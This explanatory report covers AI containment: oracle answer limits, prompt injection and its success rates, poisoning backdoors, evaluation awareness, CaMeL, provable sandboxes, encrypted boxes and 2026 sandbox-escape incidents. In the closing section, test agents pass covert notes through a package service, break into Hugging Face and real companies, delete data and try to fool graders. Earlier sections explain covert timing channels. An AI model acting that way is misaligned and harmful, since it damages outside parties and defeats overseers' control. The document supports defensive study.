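In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong considered restricting an oracle to three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that each answer carries at most 1.6 bits. He expected that the system would then take considerably longer to manipulate people into giving it more power. The risk rises with every extra question and every extra option. A system that may give a probability to three significant figures has roughly a thousand options and can send about 10 bits per answer, although people may then need to ask fewer follow-up questions.

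A system that can only choose from a menu of answers can't make promises, construct a long argument or hand over a program for someone to run. People can also examine every option before they ask, and remove any they couldn't accept. If engineers list eight components and ask which one to replace, the worst answer wastes the cost of a component and leaves the fault in place.

That check becomes harder as the answers add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can combine in about a million ways, and nobody will examine them all in advance. A menu restricts only the legitimate channel. If an answer can arrive in any of 16 different minutes, its timing can carry 4 bits, more than the "yes" or "no" itself. The engineers could prevent this by having a separate device release every answer at noon, which is Lampson's remedy of taking the channel out of the program's control. Armstrong also suggested resetting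 the system after each run, which would block some plans that depend on many answers. Lampson had similarly required that a confined program keep no memory from one use to the next.

The biggest drawback of a menu is that it excludes anything nobody outside has thought of. Some drugs are proteins, which are chains of smaller units called amino acids. A chain of 100, with 20 possible amino acids at each position, takes about 432 bits to specify. A system giving one yes-or-no answer a day would need 14 months to send that design and almost 22,000 years to send a one-megabyte drawing of a machine. People could ask questions faster, but that would only widen the channel. Once they have all 432 bits, they have the system's complete design, just as if it had printed the formula on the first day.

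Menus can still help with research when people supply the candidates. If chemists have already made 1,000 compounds, a system needs only 10 bits to tell them which to test first, and the test will show whether the choice was good. A menu works less well when an answer's value lies in its reasons. If a boxed system had answered only "yes" when asked whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, mathematicians would have learned almost nothing, because most of them already believed it and they could not have checked the answer. Most practical advice can't be checked automatically the way the full proof can, so an explanation that helps a careful reader find a mistake also gives the system more room to persuade.

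Armstrong recognised that even very short answers could push human development in a particular direction. The engineers at the plant might ask the model each week whether to adopt one proposed change. A model limited to "yes" and "no" could redesign much of the factory within a few years by approving some proposals and rejecting others, and its answers would total fewer bits than a single web search.

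## What can the incoming data do to the system?

Incoming data can steer a model while it works, alter it during training, and give it information about its surroundings and the people who run it. The engineers at the plant can restrict the model to "yes" and "no" and still get a bad answer if something in the records they carried in has changed how the model decides.

### How a model mistakes data for an instruction

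A language model receives a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. It predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The developer's rules, the user's request and any web page the model has opened are all part of the same sequence. A *prompt injection* is text in the incoming data that the model treats as an instruction, although it did not come from the user.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how an *agent*, a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, handles the request "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet." The software around the model starts a list of messages with the developer's rules and the user's request. When the model outputs a request for the forecast, the software fetches the forecast and adds it to the same list. The model then receives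 the whole list again and chooses its next step. This repeats until the spreadsheet is finished.

Suppose the forecast page also tells readers to record every day next week as sunny, perhaps as a joke or as part of a competition for human visitors. That instruction joins the list along with the forecast, and it looks like a detail about how to do the job. If the model follows it, the agent types "sunny" seven times and reports that the forecast is in the spreadsheet, and the user may not notice the error until it rains.

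Developers try to prevent this by labelling outside text as data and by training models to give the user's instructions priority. Both measures make the model more likely to follow the user rather than the outside text, but they are weaker than a rule enforced by software. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the problem with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, somebody types a command into a form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can fix that completely by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, since it only predicts the next token.

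David C concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. He called a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they lack the authority to do themselves. If a job cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model.

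The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Not What You've Signed Up For*, Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker with no access to the system can carry out the attack by leaving text where the system will later read it. They demonstrated this *indirect* form on products that included Microsoft's Bing Chat.

A sandbox can limit the damage a misled agent does, but it doesn't stop the agent from being wrong about whose instructions it is following. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents, including one designed with security as a main goal and another that runs inside a sandbox. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same sequence.

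Cutting the live connection does not remove this risk, because a stored copy of outside data can also contain instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had a browsing task but no internet access. The computer held a simulated message board filled with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed its instructions in 52%. The newer GPT-6 Astra engaged in 27% and followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the figures are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use.

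### How often injections succeed

Developers now publish success rates for attacks on their own models. The table combines figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's figures come from VentureBeat's reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security company that tests models with attacks collected in public competitions.

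| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, without safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
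| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% |

Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. The September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. In OpenAI's internal tests, models went from resisting 96.23% of indirect attacks to resisting 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 476.

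The setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, that figure would have passed 99% within 25 attempts, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

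Defenses improved in 2026, and a low failure rate may be good enough for a weather spreadsheet. It is less reassuring for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day. At OpenAI's rate of 1 in 476, an agent that met 1,000 hostile pages like those in the test would follow the instructions on about two of them. Even zero failures in the 129 browser scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and that assumes the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent meets. Real attacks aren't random, because attackers look for whatever the developer failed to test.

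Willison described a public challenge in which people tried 6,000 times to get an agent running on Opus 4.6 to reveal a secret by email, and nobody succeeded. He took this as a sign that training against injections works, but he still advised against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

### Data that alters the model during training

An injection lasts as long as the text stays in the model's context, while training data can have a lasting effect because training changes the model itself. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in Willison (2025), treated the two as one problem and said that any AI that may encounter untrusted training data or input is vulnerable.

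*Data poisoning* means putting material into a model's training data to change how the model behaves. One form creates a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data. That would make large models safer, because the same percentage of a larger dataset is more documents. In October 2025, Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The backdoor they chose was harmless and made a model produce gibberish whenever a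 certain phrase appeared in its input.

The researchers trained each model on an amount of ordinary text suited to its size, mixed with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half or double that amount of ordinary text, and they repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all. To measure the effect of the poisoning, they compared how random each model's output was with and without the trigger phrase.

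One hundred poisoned documents did not reliably produce the backdoor, but 250 did at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. A plausible reason is that a rare trigger phrase hardly appears in ordinary text, so adding more ordinary text does little to weaken what the model learns from the poisoned documents.

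The result undermines the idea that a large training set protects a model, because anyone can write 250 web pages. Getting those pages into a developer's training data is harder, since developers remove duplicates and filter what they collect. The largest model in the study was small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. The study did not establish that so few documents could make a much larger model do something complicated, or that the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product.

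Poisoning matters for boxing because it happens before anybody closes the box. The factory could install a model with a backdoor and test it for weeks without seeing anything odd. If the trigger phrase appeared in a supplier's invoice, the engineer would carry it into the locked room on the drive. Training can also change a model without any attacker, for instance when developers train it using records of which answers users approved.

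### Information about the box and its keepers

Accurate data supplied in good faith can also create a risk, because the system can use it to learn its location. *Input boxing* is the proposal to contain a system by limiting what it knows about the outside world, whereas most boxing schemes restrict what comes out. A system with no information about the building, the network or the people on duty cannot make a plan that depends on them.

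Suppose a system holds I bits of relevant information about the outside, and the least demanding escape plan requires N bits. The system is input-boxed as long as I is less than N. This approach is appealing because greater intelligence would not help a system escape if it lacked the information. The proposal draws on the limit that Touchette and Lloyd proved.

A keypad lock shows the appeal and the difficulty of input boxing. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, or about 13.3 bits, and a system with no information about the code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. But the code might open a room containing a million pages, so a very small leak can have a very large effect. Supporters of input boxing can reply that the code is useful only if the system can then enter the room and read, which a proper input box would also prevent. That is true, but it means the operators have to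 control every later source of information, including the keypad, which reveals a little about the code each time it rejects a guess.

Nobody knows how to calculate N for a real system, since that would require a list of every plan that might work. Some plans may need hardly any information, just as Touchette and Lloyd's reset button works whichever position the switch is in. Their theorem limits how much disorder a controller can remove, but a plan may succeed by luck or do harm without precise control.

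The more practical objection is that today's models already have much of the information. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 lists public information from the internet among the model's training data and gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2026. The public internet includes manuals for the software that sandboxes run on, research on how to contain AI, and the writing about human psychology that Chalmers wanted to keep out of a leakproof simulation.

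Operators can still withhold facts that training does not supply, such as who is on duty tonight or which version of a program the factory uses. They can also delay the data, which would make it less useful for anything that depends on speed. But a capable model can work things out from the data it receives. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises concerns about models that recognise when someone is testing them. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated scenarios, looking for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. It found strong signs of this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

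The same post criticises Anthropic for being unclear about how common this awareness is and for giving little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. Even so, the figures are a problem for input boxing, which depends on the system knowing little about its situation. They also matter for a box used as a quarantine, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

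Developers could remove text about sandboxes and AI safety from the training data, but the model would then be worse at legitimate computer security work. The factory faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If the cracks began when a new night crew started, staff rotas might explain them, but the model would also learn from the rotas who will be in the building.

### CaMeL: separating instructions from data

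If a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, ordinary software around it can enforce the distinction. David C recommends this, along with a rule from an online discussion that a model processing information from someone should have no more privileges than that person. At the plant, a model reading a supplier's invoices should be able to do only what the engineers would let the supplier do.

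Debenedetti, Shumailov, Fan and colleagues (2025) developed a more detailed design called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. CaMeL divides the work between two models and an *interpreter*, an ordinary program that carries out a plan step by step. The *privileged* model sees the user's request but never the outside data. That data goes to the *quarantined* model, which has no tools.

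Take the weather request again. The privileged model turns it into a short program:

1. Fetch next week's forecast.
2. Ask the quarantined model to extract the weather for each day.
3. Write the results in the spreadsheet.

The interpreter then runs the program, which passes the forecast page to the quarantined model. The model returns its answer in the format the program specifies. This model is itself contained, and its output is tightly restricted. If it cannot find what it needs, it can report only that the information is insufficient. It cannot explain what is missing, because an explanation could carry an instruction back to the privileged model.

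Suppose the forecast page contained an instruction to email the spreadsheet to a stranger. The quarantined model might try to follow it, but that model has no email tool, and the program has no step for sending an email. The page cannot add one because the privileged model wrote the program without seeing the page.

Fixing the steps in advance isn't enough. If the user asks the agent to send a spreadsheet to the address in some meeting notes, anyone who can edit the notes can change where it goes without changing the steps. CaMeL attaches labels, which it calls *capabilities*, to every piece of data. They record where the data came from and who may read it, and the interpreter carries them over to anything it computes from that data. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. A policy might allow the spreadsheet to go only to people who already have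 permission to read it. For anyone else, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user.

CaMeL guarantees that outside data cannot add steps to the plan, and that data reaches a tool only when the policy allows it. The guarantee holds even if an injection completely fools the quarantined model, so it is different in kind from a low attack success rate on a test. It depends on a correct interpreter, a sensible policy, and a user who hasn't pasted hostile text into the request. Some information can still leak indirectly. If a program fetches a page once for every item in a private list, the page's owner can learn the length of the list by counting the visits. Lampson described this kind of covert channel.

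Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

The loss falls mainly on work where the next step depends on what was in the last document. A user who tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email wants it to take instructions from outside data, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. Similarly, an engineer diagnosing a fault may find something odd in the furnace log and use it to decide what to check next, but a planner that never sees the log has to anticipate the possibilities.

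CaMeL also protects actions better than it protects answers. When reading the original forecast page with the line about sunshine, the quarantined model could still return "sunny" for all seven days. The interpreter would write that in the spreadsheet, since it breaks no rule about where data may go. The boxed model at the plant has no email or spreadsheet to misuse and produces only a page of advice. If a line in the maintenance records leads it to blame the wrong supplier, CaMeL's policies have no forbidden action to block, and the engineers would see what looks like an ordinary diagnosis.

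## Can anyone prove that a box will hold?

The engineers could test their locked computer for a year and still not know what it would do the next day. They would learn more from a proof, either that the program inside will never do harm or that the box will stop it if it tries. The best-known impossibility result on this subject is about the program, although its title suggests it is about the box.

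Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle. They define a system as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would have to examine each program and its input and allow only the harmless ones, whereas a locked room treats every program alike. The strategy therefore needs a perfect way to detect whether running a program on a given input would hurt anyone.

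### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten finishes, and one that keeps adding one to a number never does. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that no such number exists. The program will eventually stop if the conjecture is false and run forever if it is true. While it is still running, someone watching can't tell whether it will never stop or just hasn't reached such a number yet.

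The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always works out, in a finite time, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts. The program would loop forever if the prediction was "finishes" and stop if it was "runs forever", so the procedure would be wrong in both cases.

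Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm detector would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist either:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, only if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T only computes. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T finishes, and does none if T runs forever.
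4. Apply the detector to HaltHarm. A verdict of "harmful" means that T finishes, and "harmless" means that it doesn't. The detector would work for every T and I, so it would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and opens a safe if it finds one. Anyone who could certify that this program will never open the safe would have proved the conjecture. If a program ever opens the safe, someone who watches for long enough will see it happen, but no procedure can certify every program that never does.

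### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that judges every possible program correctly. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects that engineers do not need such a procedure. It points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

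A proof about one program can cover infinitely many situations without checking each one. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe the usual method of finding an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start, stays true after every step and rules out the bad outcome. Suppose the plant wrote a small program to pass the model's requests to the furnace. The temperature starts at 700 degrees, each request can move it up or down by one degree, and the program ignores any request that would take it above 750. The invariant is "at most 750", which is true at the start and which no step can make false. The program will therefore never set the furnace above 750, no matter how many requests arrive or how intelligent the system sending them is.

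Operators can also refuse to run any program that hasn't been proved safe. Pérez-Acle cites the eBPF verifier, which admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe. This rule also excludes some harmless programs. One such program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable verifier can never certify it, because the program would then find the certificate and open the safe. Its search therefore never succeeds, and the program does no harm.

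Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the impossibility paper, says in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* that people waiting for a containment algorithm might not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the harmful AI. Operators can remove that uncertainty by setting a deadline and treating a late answer as a refusal, but they would then reject even more programs that are harmless.

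Another objection is that real computers have limited memory, while Turing's theorem concerns machines with no such limit. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle somebody could check them all. Kang and Kim accept this but doubt that it helps. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

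Limiting how long a program can run doesn't always make its behavior quick to predict. Pérez-Acle proved that any checker that always correctly predicts whether a program will misbehave within its time limit must, for some programs, take about as long as that limit. In the worst case, predicting what a program will do in an hour is no quicker than running it for an hour in a sandbox that blocks the forbidden action, which is an argument for using boxes.

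Hard cases are rare among ordinary programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, and 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but a 128-step test missed none. He concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". That is reassuring for most software, but less so for a box, which has to hold even if the system inside is adversarial.

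The theorem also does not rule out containment by physical isolation. The third step of the proof depends on isolation, since it assumes that T can run without affecting anyone. A computer buried under a dozen metres of concrete could be harmless, though it may also be useless.

### Why the result might still matter

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection that engineers can verify particular programs. They argued that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in scheduling trains, and that a superintelligent system could not be restricted in this way. It would have to be able to run any program and take the state of the world as input. They thought it would need both abilities to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. If so, the outside information that makes a system useful would also prevent anyone from proving that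 it will stay contained.

They granted that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that their phones will not start a nuclear war. It was not obvious to them whether the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligent system. At best, they wrote, people would have to accept a small but positive error rate when judging whether a machine is harmful.

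CSER replied that a system able to run any program doesn't have to do so. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but people have reasons for the computations they choose. Designers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary programs. That was easier to imagine in 2021 than it is now, when agents routinely write and run new programs. Still, those programs pass through ordinary software, which can check or refuse each one.

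*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes building AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned, with a guarantee that the system always stops. Developers instead train today's language models and then test the results.

Defining "harm" is probably a bigger obstacle than the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, for the sake of argument, that people could state the rules of control in a precise programming language. A programmer can write a limit of 750 degrees in one line of code, but nobody has written a line that means "harms no one". Without one, a verifier can't prove that a system is harmless.

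### A kernel with a proof

A proof about the box is more promising, because designers can keep the box small and decide exactly what it should do. Kang and Kim note that a sandbox replaces a claim about the program inside with the claim that every path out of the box passes through the *monitor*, the software that blocks forbidden actions.

In most computers, much of this work is done by the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory and devices that each program can use. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel. *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* presents a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code does what an abstract specification requires. According to the seL4 project, the proof also implies that the kernel is free of several classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of an allotted piece of memory.

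The project publishes a list of what it takes for granted, *What the Proofs Assume*:

- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code, on one family of processors, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have loaded the kernel properly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, without going through the processor, are either absent or well behaved.
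- The model of the hardware includes every channel that could leak information.

The project's developers know that the last assumption is false. The proof that secrets do not leak covers storage channels inside the kernel, but not timing channels, which are among the covert channels Lampson described. The list of assumptions is still useful, because people who want to trust the kernel can focus on a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code.

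A proof also needs a reliable checker. Kang and Kim report that in 2026 AI systems helped find several errors in the core of Lean, the language used for the Riemann proof, and that an OpenAI agent used one of them to derive a false statement. Lean's developers fixed the errors. Checking a proof with several independent programs also reduces the risk.

The proof must also describe the system that people actually install. Kang and Kim attribute OpenAI's loss of containment in July 2026, when agents left a closed test environment, to a component that could do something the tested model of the system left out. A valid proof about that model would not have prevented the escape.

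In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) used the kernel to contain AI agents by running each agent and each tool in its own compartment. An agent could use a tool only if the kernel had given it permission. On AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks on which CaMeL was tested, this cut the success rate of prompt injections from 48% to 7%. Alhindi also analysed the permissions of all the agents together and found unsafe combinations that checking each agent alone would miss. Some of the attacks that still succeeded may have misused tools the agent had permission to use, which a kernel does not block.

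### Running a program under encryption

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes a box that would also deal with channels such as heat and radio emissions. It relies on *fully homomorphic encryption*, a way of computing on data without being able to read it.

For example, someone can have a clerk add 5 and 7 without revealing the numbers or their sum. The owner of the numbers adds a secret 1,000 to the first and a secret 2,000 to the second, then gives the clerk 1,005 and 2,007. The clerk returns 3,012, and the owner subtracts 3,000 to get 12. This trick works only for addition. The cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first scheme that works for any computation, which he described in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*.

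In Christiano's box, operators encrypt the AI program along with all the data it needs, and run it in that form. A second program checks the answer while it is still encrypted. The operators first decrypt only the result of the check, a single bit, and then decrypt the answer only if it passed.

The guarantee follows from the encryption. If the AI could make the computer run hotter in some revealing pattern, an observer could distinguish an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure and the key is well isolated, running the AI has no effect on the outside world that any feasible computation could detect. The security of known schemes depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, which people believe but have not proved.

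Christiano's main example was asking a dangerous AI to design a safe one. Yudkowsky commented that people were very unlikely to be able to verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. But his method doesn't depend on that example, because it would suit any problem whose answer a program can check.

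The practical difficulty with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is speed. *FHE can't save us* (2024) puts the slowdown at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. An answer that normally takes a minute would take almost 17 hours at the lower figure and nearly two years at the higher one. The post also says that multiplying two encrypted numbers takes nine seconds. Without encryption this takes nanoseconds, so the slowdown would be billions of times, and the range is only a rough guide. The post describes encrypted training of a leading model as infeasible for the foreseeable future.

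Running a trained model takes much less computation than training one. *Cachemir* (2026) applied encrypted computation to three small language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and *TurboFHE* (2026) automatically divides encrypted computation among several graphics processors. This research is meant to protect users' private data, but a box could use the same techniques.

A July 2026 post, *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, recommends splitting the program among three computers instead. Each receives a share that looks random on its own, and they compute the result together without any of them learning what the program is. This method needs no unproved mathematical assumption, and in a small demonstration it ran only about three times slower than normal. But the demonstration kept all three shares on one machine. In a real box, the computers would have to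 be far enough apart that none could pick up another's signals. The post suggests at least a kilometre, and the computers would have to exchange messages over that distance throughout the calculation.

### What the proofs let through

A verified kernel and an encrypted box both close unwanted paths, but neither is meant to stop an answer that the operators have asked for. Christiano pointed out that if a problem has several correct solutions, the AI can influence people by choosing which one to provide. If eight different repairs would all stop the cracks, the choice among them carries three bits of information, even though each repair would pass a check for correctness.

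Requests for data get through the same way. If a model in an encrypted box needed data from the supplier's database, somebody would have to decrypt its request before sending it.

A proof can cover the AI's answer itself only when people can state exactly what makes an answer acceptable, as they can for a theorem. A verified kernel will still deliver a wrong diagnosis to the screen, because its specification requires only that it deliver the output it is given.

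## What happened when AI models were tested in closed environments in 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox. The company had "tested and validated" it, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but nobody had proved that it would hold. By early August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new models, had disclosed incidents of their own. In all three cases, models taking cybersecurity tests ended up acting on real computers whose owners had nothing to do with the tests. In October, Anthropic described a fourth group of cases, from other evaluations and from its staff's use of Claude.

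The usual cybersecurity test is a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag. To learn what a model could do in an attacker's hands, developers switch off protections that customers' versions have, especially *classifiers*, which are filters that block hacking and other dangerous uses. A capable model with reduced safeguards then spends hours or days attempting break-ins, and the testers rely on the closed environment to keep it from reaching outside systems.

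### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI intended the sandbox to keep its agents off the internet and, in most runs, apart from one another. The one remaining link to the outside was Artifactory, a service that fetches software packages from public collections. OpenAI ran the service on its own network and left it open because agents that write programs often need to install other people's software. The sandbox in effect had an allowlist with a single entry, and many of the agents shared one Artifactory login.

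According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble began in training, with impossible tasks. On 8 May an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents, but the sandbox gave it no way to open the links. It tried to reach the internet through the package service, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later another agent, which needed a protein database it couldn't open, deliberately left a note asking for someone to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as what Lampson would have called a storage channel. At this stage they were not exploiting any flaw, since the shared login already let them write to the service.

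| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Began exchanging notes through the package service | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the same service | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator control of the service | |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the run did not have to stop |
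| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Took the service offline and cancelled the agents' logins |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Restarted the cybersecurity tests |
| 10 July | Found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed online and shared them | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 13–19 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
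| 19–21 July | | OpenAI investigated an alert, traced the attack to its own models and disclosed this |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. The team that saw the message board in late May did not get the news to the people who later ran the incident response. On 27 June, responders linked the activity to agents using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network, but the run continued. After the outage in July, staff repaired the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests within two days. The model that drove the attack had trained during the weeks when the first message board was in use. OpenAI also had software that reads a model's *chain of thought*,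 the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but was not running it on these tests. The company later calculated that this monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit flaws in software. Before the incident, 198 of these tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the July message board came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board. Those 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt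 is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The attack gained the agents nothing. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described models that were "hyperfocused" on the test and went to Hugging Face for the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it.

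The agents ran programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. They also used accounts on four other services without permission and took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

### Anthropic's four incidents

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three happened in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, and Anthropic believed this too. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so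 the models could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier.

That search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's assessment of 9 September, the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

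- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target, and attacked a real company with the same name. It did this in four separate runs. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public collection from which people install most Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database.
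- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the company was real, and stopped.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found no way to do so.

PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. The January incident went undiscovered for seven months.

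Other developers' models had used the same faulty environment. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website while running in it, again because the site's name matched that of a fictional target. Models from two companies, with different training, had made the same mistake, which is good evidence that the environment made the mistake likely.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

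AISI deliberately left the internet connection open because its agents needed to download tools and its evaluators wanted to see what the models could do under the conditions a real attacker would have. The sandbox was there only to protect AISI's own systems, which stayed safe because no agent tried to break out. Willison was surprised that AISI didn't restrict the agents' network access, and called what followed "entirely unsurprising".

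Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test.

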